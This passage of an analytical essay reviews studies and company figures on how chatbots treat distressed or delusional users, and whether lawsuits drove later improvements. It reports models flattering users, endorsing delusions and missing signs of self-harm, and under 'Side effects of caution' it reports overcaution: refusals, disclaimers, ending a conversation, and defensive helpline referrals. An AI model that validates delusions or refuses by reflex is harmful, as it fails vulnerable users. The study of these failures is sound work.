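They link the improvement to public backlash and lawsuits, but OpenAI released GPT-5 almost three weeks before the Raines sued, so that suit can't explain how the model behaved at launch, though it could have contributed to a later change. In mid-August 2025, when testers used GPT-5's chat model through the API, harmful behaviors outnumbered protective ones by about ten to one. By early October, the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. The Raines sued between the two tests, but OpenAI was also working with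 clinicians during that period, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the suit contributed to the change.

*DelusionEval* covers more developers. When the researchers replayed the conversations, GPT-4o endorsed or encouraged delusions in 50.3 percent of its replies, compared with 15.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.4. Sycophancy fell less, from 35.5 to about 21 percent, roughly the rate of GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o. Grok 4.20 still reinforced delusions in about 70 percent of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sycophantic model, at 37.6 percent. Within a model family, newer and larger models were not consistently better.

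Long conversations remained a weakness. When 350 earlier messages were included, a model failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. OpenAI and Google both supported the research, though its results were unfavorable to both companies.

In the most recent study of vulnerable users, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether chatbots detect distress at all. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London and wrote a conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. The user also mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either together in the last message or one at a time over 21 turns. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, and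 the researchers counted how often each model met that standard.

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

A chatbot that supplies a recipe and ignores a remark about not sleeping gives the user what he asked for but neglects what he needs. A sycophancy score wouldn't measure this, because the chatbot isn't flattering him. The standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 at least suggested getting support in 71 percent of the conversations with scattered signs, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. The researchers also tested the models through APIs with extended reasoning switched off, so real users of ChatGPT, which has additional safeguards, may get better responses.

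Peart and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on crises they can define, test and defend. The laws in California and New York require a response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and lawsuits tend to follow deaths. It is harder to write a rule about five passing remarks. But Anthropic is subject to the same laws, and its models did much better. Another possible reason is that Anthropic asks Claude in its guidelines to protect users' interests and volunteer information they would want, while OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to override what the user has asked for. The study can't show which explanation is right.

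### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress. It also reported how well GPT-5 handled difficult test conversations before and after that month's update.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | GPT-5 compliance, August | GPT-5 compliance, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
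| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, the first row represents about 560,000 people. Some people belong in more than one row. The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement can alter the estimates considerably.

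"Compliance" means that an automated grader judged the reply to follow OpenAI's own guidelines. By that measure, failures in conversations about psychosis and other serious symptoms fell 89 percent, from 73 to 8 percent. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers. The two comparisons used different conversations and different earlier models, so their results need not match. Because OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the automated test, the clinicians' figure is probably the better guide to what patients would notice, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

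OpenAI reported further gains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), with safe responses improving by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. This figure is difficult to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 20 to 30 percent and one from 60 to 90 percent are both improvements of 50 percent.

These figures don't measure everyday flattery, but OpenAI reported a test that does when it released GPT-5. It said the share of sycophantic replies to prompts meant to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. OpenAI had therefore acted on its May 2025 promise to test for sycophancy. Outsiders can't repeat the test, and the results on ChatGPT's website suggest that it captures only part of the problem.

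### Side effects of caution

Some of the new safeguards could protect developers from lawsuits more than they protect users. It is hard to establish whether developers added them for that reason, because most of the safeguards also help some users.

Chatbots do not usually refuse outright. In *DelusionEval*, 5.4 percent of replies were refusals and 6.5 percent carried disclaimers. Refusals were more common in some conversations, such as those chosen because a chatbot had validated a user's feelings about self-harm, where they made up 13.6 percent of replies. Refusing in those conversations may prevent harm, or it may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the thirtieth and most disturbed message.

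Evasive answers are not always a reaction to lawsuits. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini, agreed with users less than older models did but were much more likely to take no position. OpenAI had released GPT-4o-mini a year before the Raines sued. Gringras found that chatbots gave physicians medical warnings that they withheld from ordinary users, which is clearer evidence of defensive practice.

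**Referrals to helplines.** GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on OpenAI's website as through the API, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Its referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. In one test, the simulated user told ChatGPT-5 that he was calling a crisis line, then that he was in an ambulance, then that he had reached the hospital. ChatGPT-5 kept replying approvingly, apparently without recognizing that he was unlikely to be typing throughout.

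Referring a user to a helpline can save a life, but it also gives the developer evidence that it acted. OpenAI has cited ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals of Adam Raine to help as evidence of this kind. If a court counted referrals in a developer's favor, it would encourage developers to produce more of them, whether or not the rest of the conversation improved.

In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", notes that a separate model writes about signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT can consult them later if a serious concern arises. The company says it keeps them only for a limited time and does not use them to personalize answers. In its own tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes about users who may have been at risk.

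Users objected when ChatGPT began switching individual messages on sensitive subjects to a more careful model in September 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged strong reactions from people who had chosen GPT-4o. ChatGPT identified the model that was answering only if the user asked.

**Reports to parents and police.** OpenAI's alerts to parents now cover eating disorders as well as self-harm. A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Would you let your teenager talk to ChatGPT alone?* explains that the alerts give limited information and no transcript. OpenAI may also involve the police in rare cases of acute distress, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI To Roll Out ChatGPT For Under-18 Users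 With Parental Control*.

False alarms are unavoidable when a system looks for something rare. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI's estimate implies. A system that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce

1,350 correct alarms + 9,985 false alarms

About 88 percent of the people it flagged would not be in danger. Showing them a helpline number would do them little harm, but a police visit could be frightening or dangerous, and a teenager who fears a call to his parents may stop confiding in anyone. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations.

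### Separating exposure from technical progress

Developers might have made most of these improvements without any lawsuits, simply because their models and training methods got better. To find out, researchers could adapt the method that Frakes and Gruber used on military hospitals. They would run the same tests on several companies' consumer products every month, and compare companies that families had sued with companies they had not. They would also compare the behavior at issue in the suits, such as encouraging delusions, with everyday flattery, which has led to few claims:

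effect of exposure = (fall in delusion failures − fall in flattery at sued companies) − (fall in delusion failures − fall in flattery at other companies)

For example, suppose that at a company families had sued, failures involving delusions fell by 30 percentage points and flattery fell by 10, while at its rivals they fell by 15 and 10. The estimated effect of exposure would be (30 − 10) − (15 − 10), or 15 percentage points. Subtracting the fall in flattery removes general improvements in each company's models, and subtracting the rivals' difference removes any progress the whole industry made in handling delusions.

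The estimate could still be wrong in either direction. Companies that have not been sued may improve their products for fear of being next, which would hide part of the effect. But families are most likely to sue over the worst product, which has the most room to improve even without a suit, and this would make the effect look larger than it is. Researchers could partly avoid both problems by testing one company's product on the same day in states with and without a chatbot law, though this comparison would not help if the company used the same safeguards everywhere. In that case, internal schedules from before and after a suit would be the best evidence.

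The evidence that lawsuits drove these changes is mixed. In *DelusionEval*, the rate of delusional replies fell by 69 percent between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, while the rate of sycophantic replies fell by about 41 percent. Legal exposure would explain the larger fall in delusional replies, since the suits concern delusions more than flattery, but so would clinicians' advice to deal with the most dangerous behavior first. Anthropic's lead in the Oxford study suggests that something other than lawsuits matters a good deal, because the company is not a defendant in any of the leading cases over users' deaths.

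Any such comparison requires a baseline from before the lawsuits. Once OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from its API in January 2027, outside researchers will be unable to run new tests on the model that most of the lawsuits concern.
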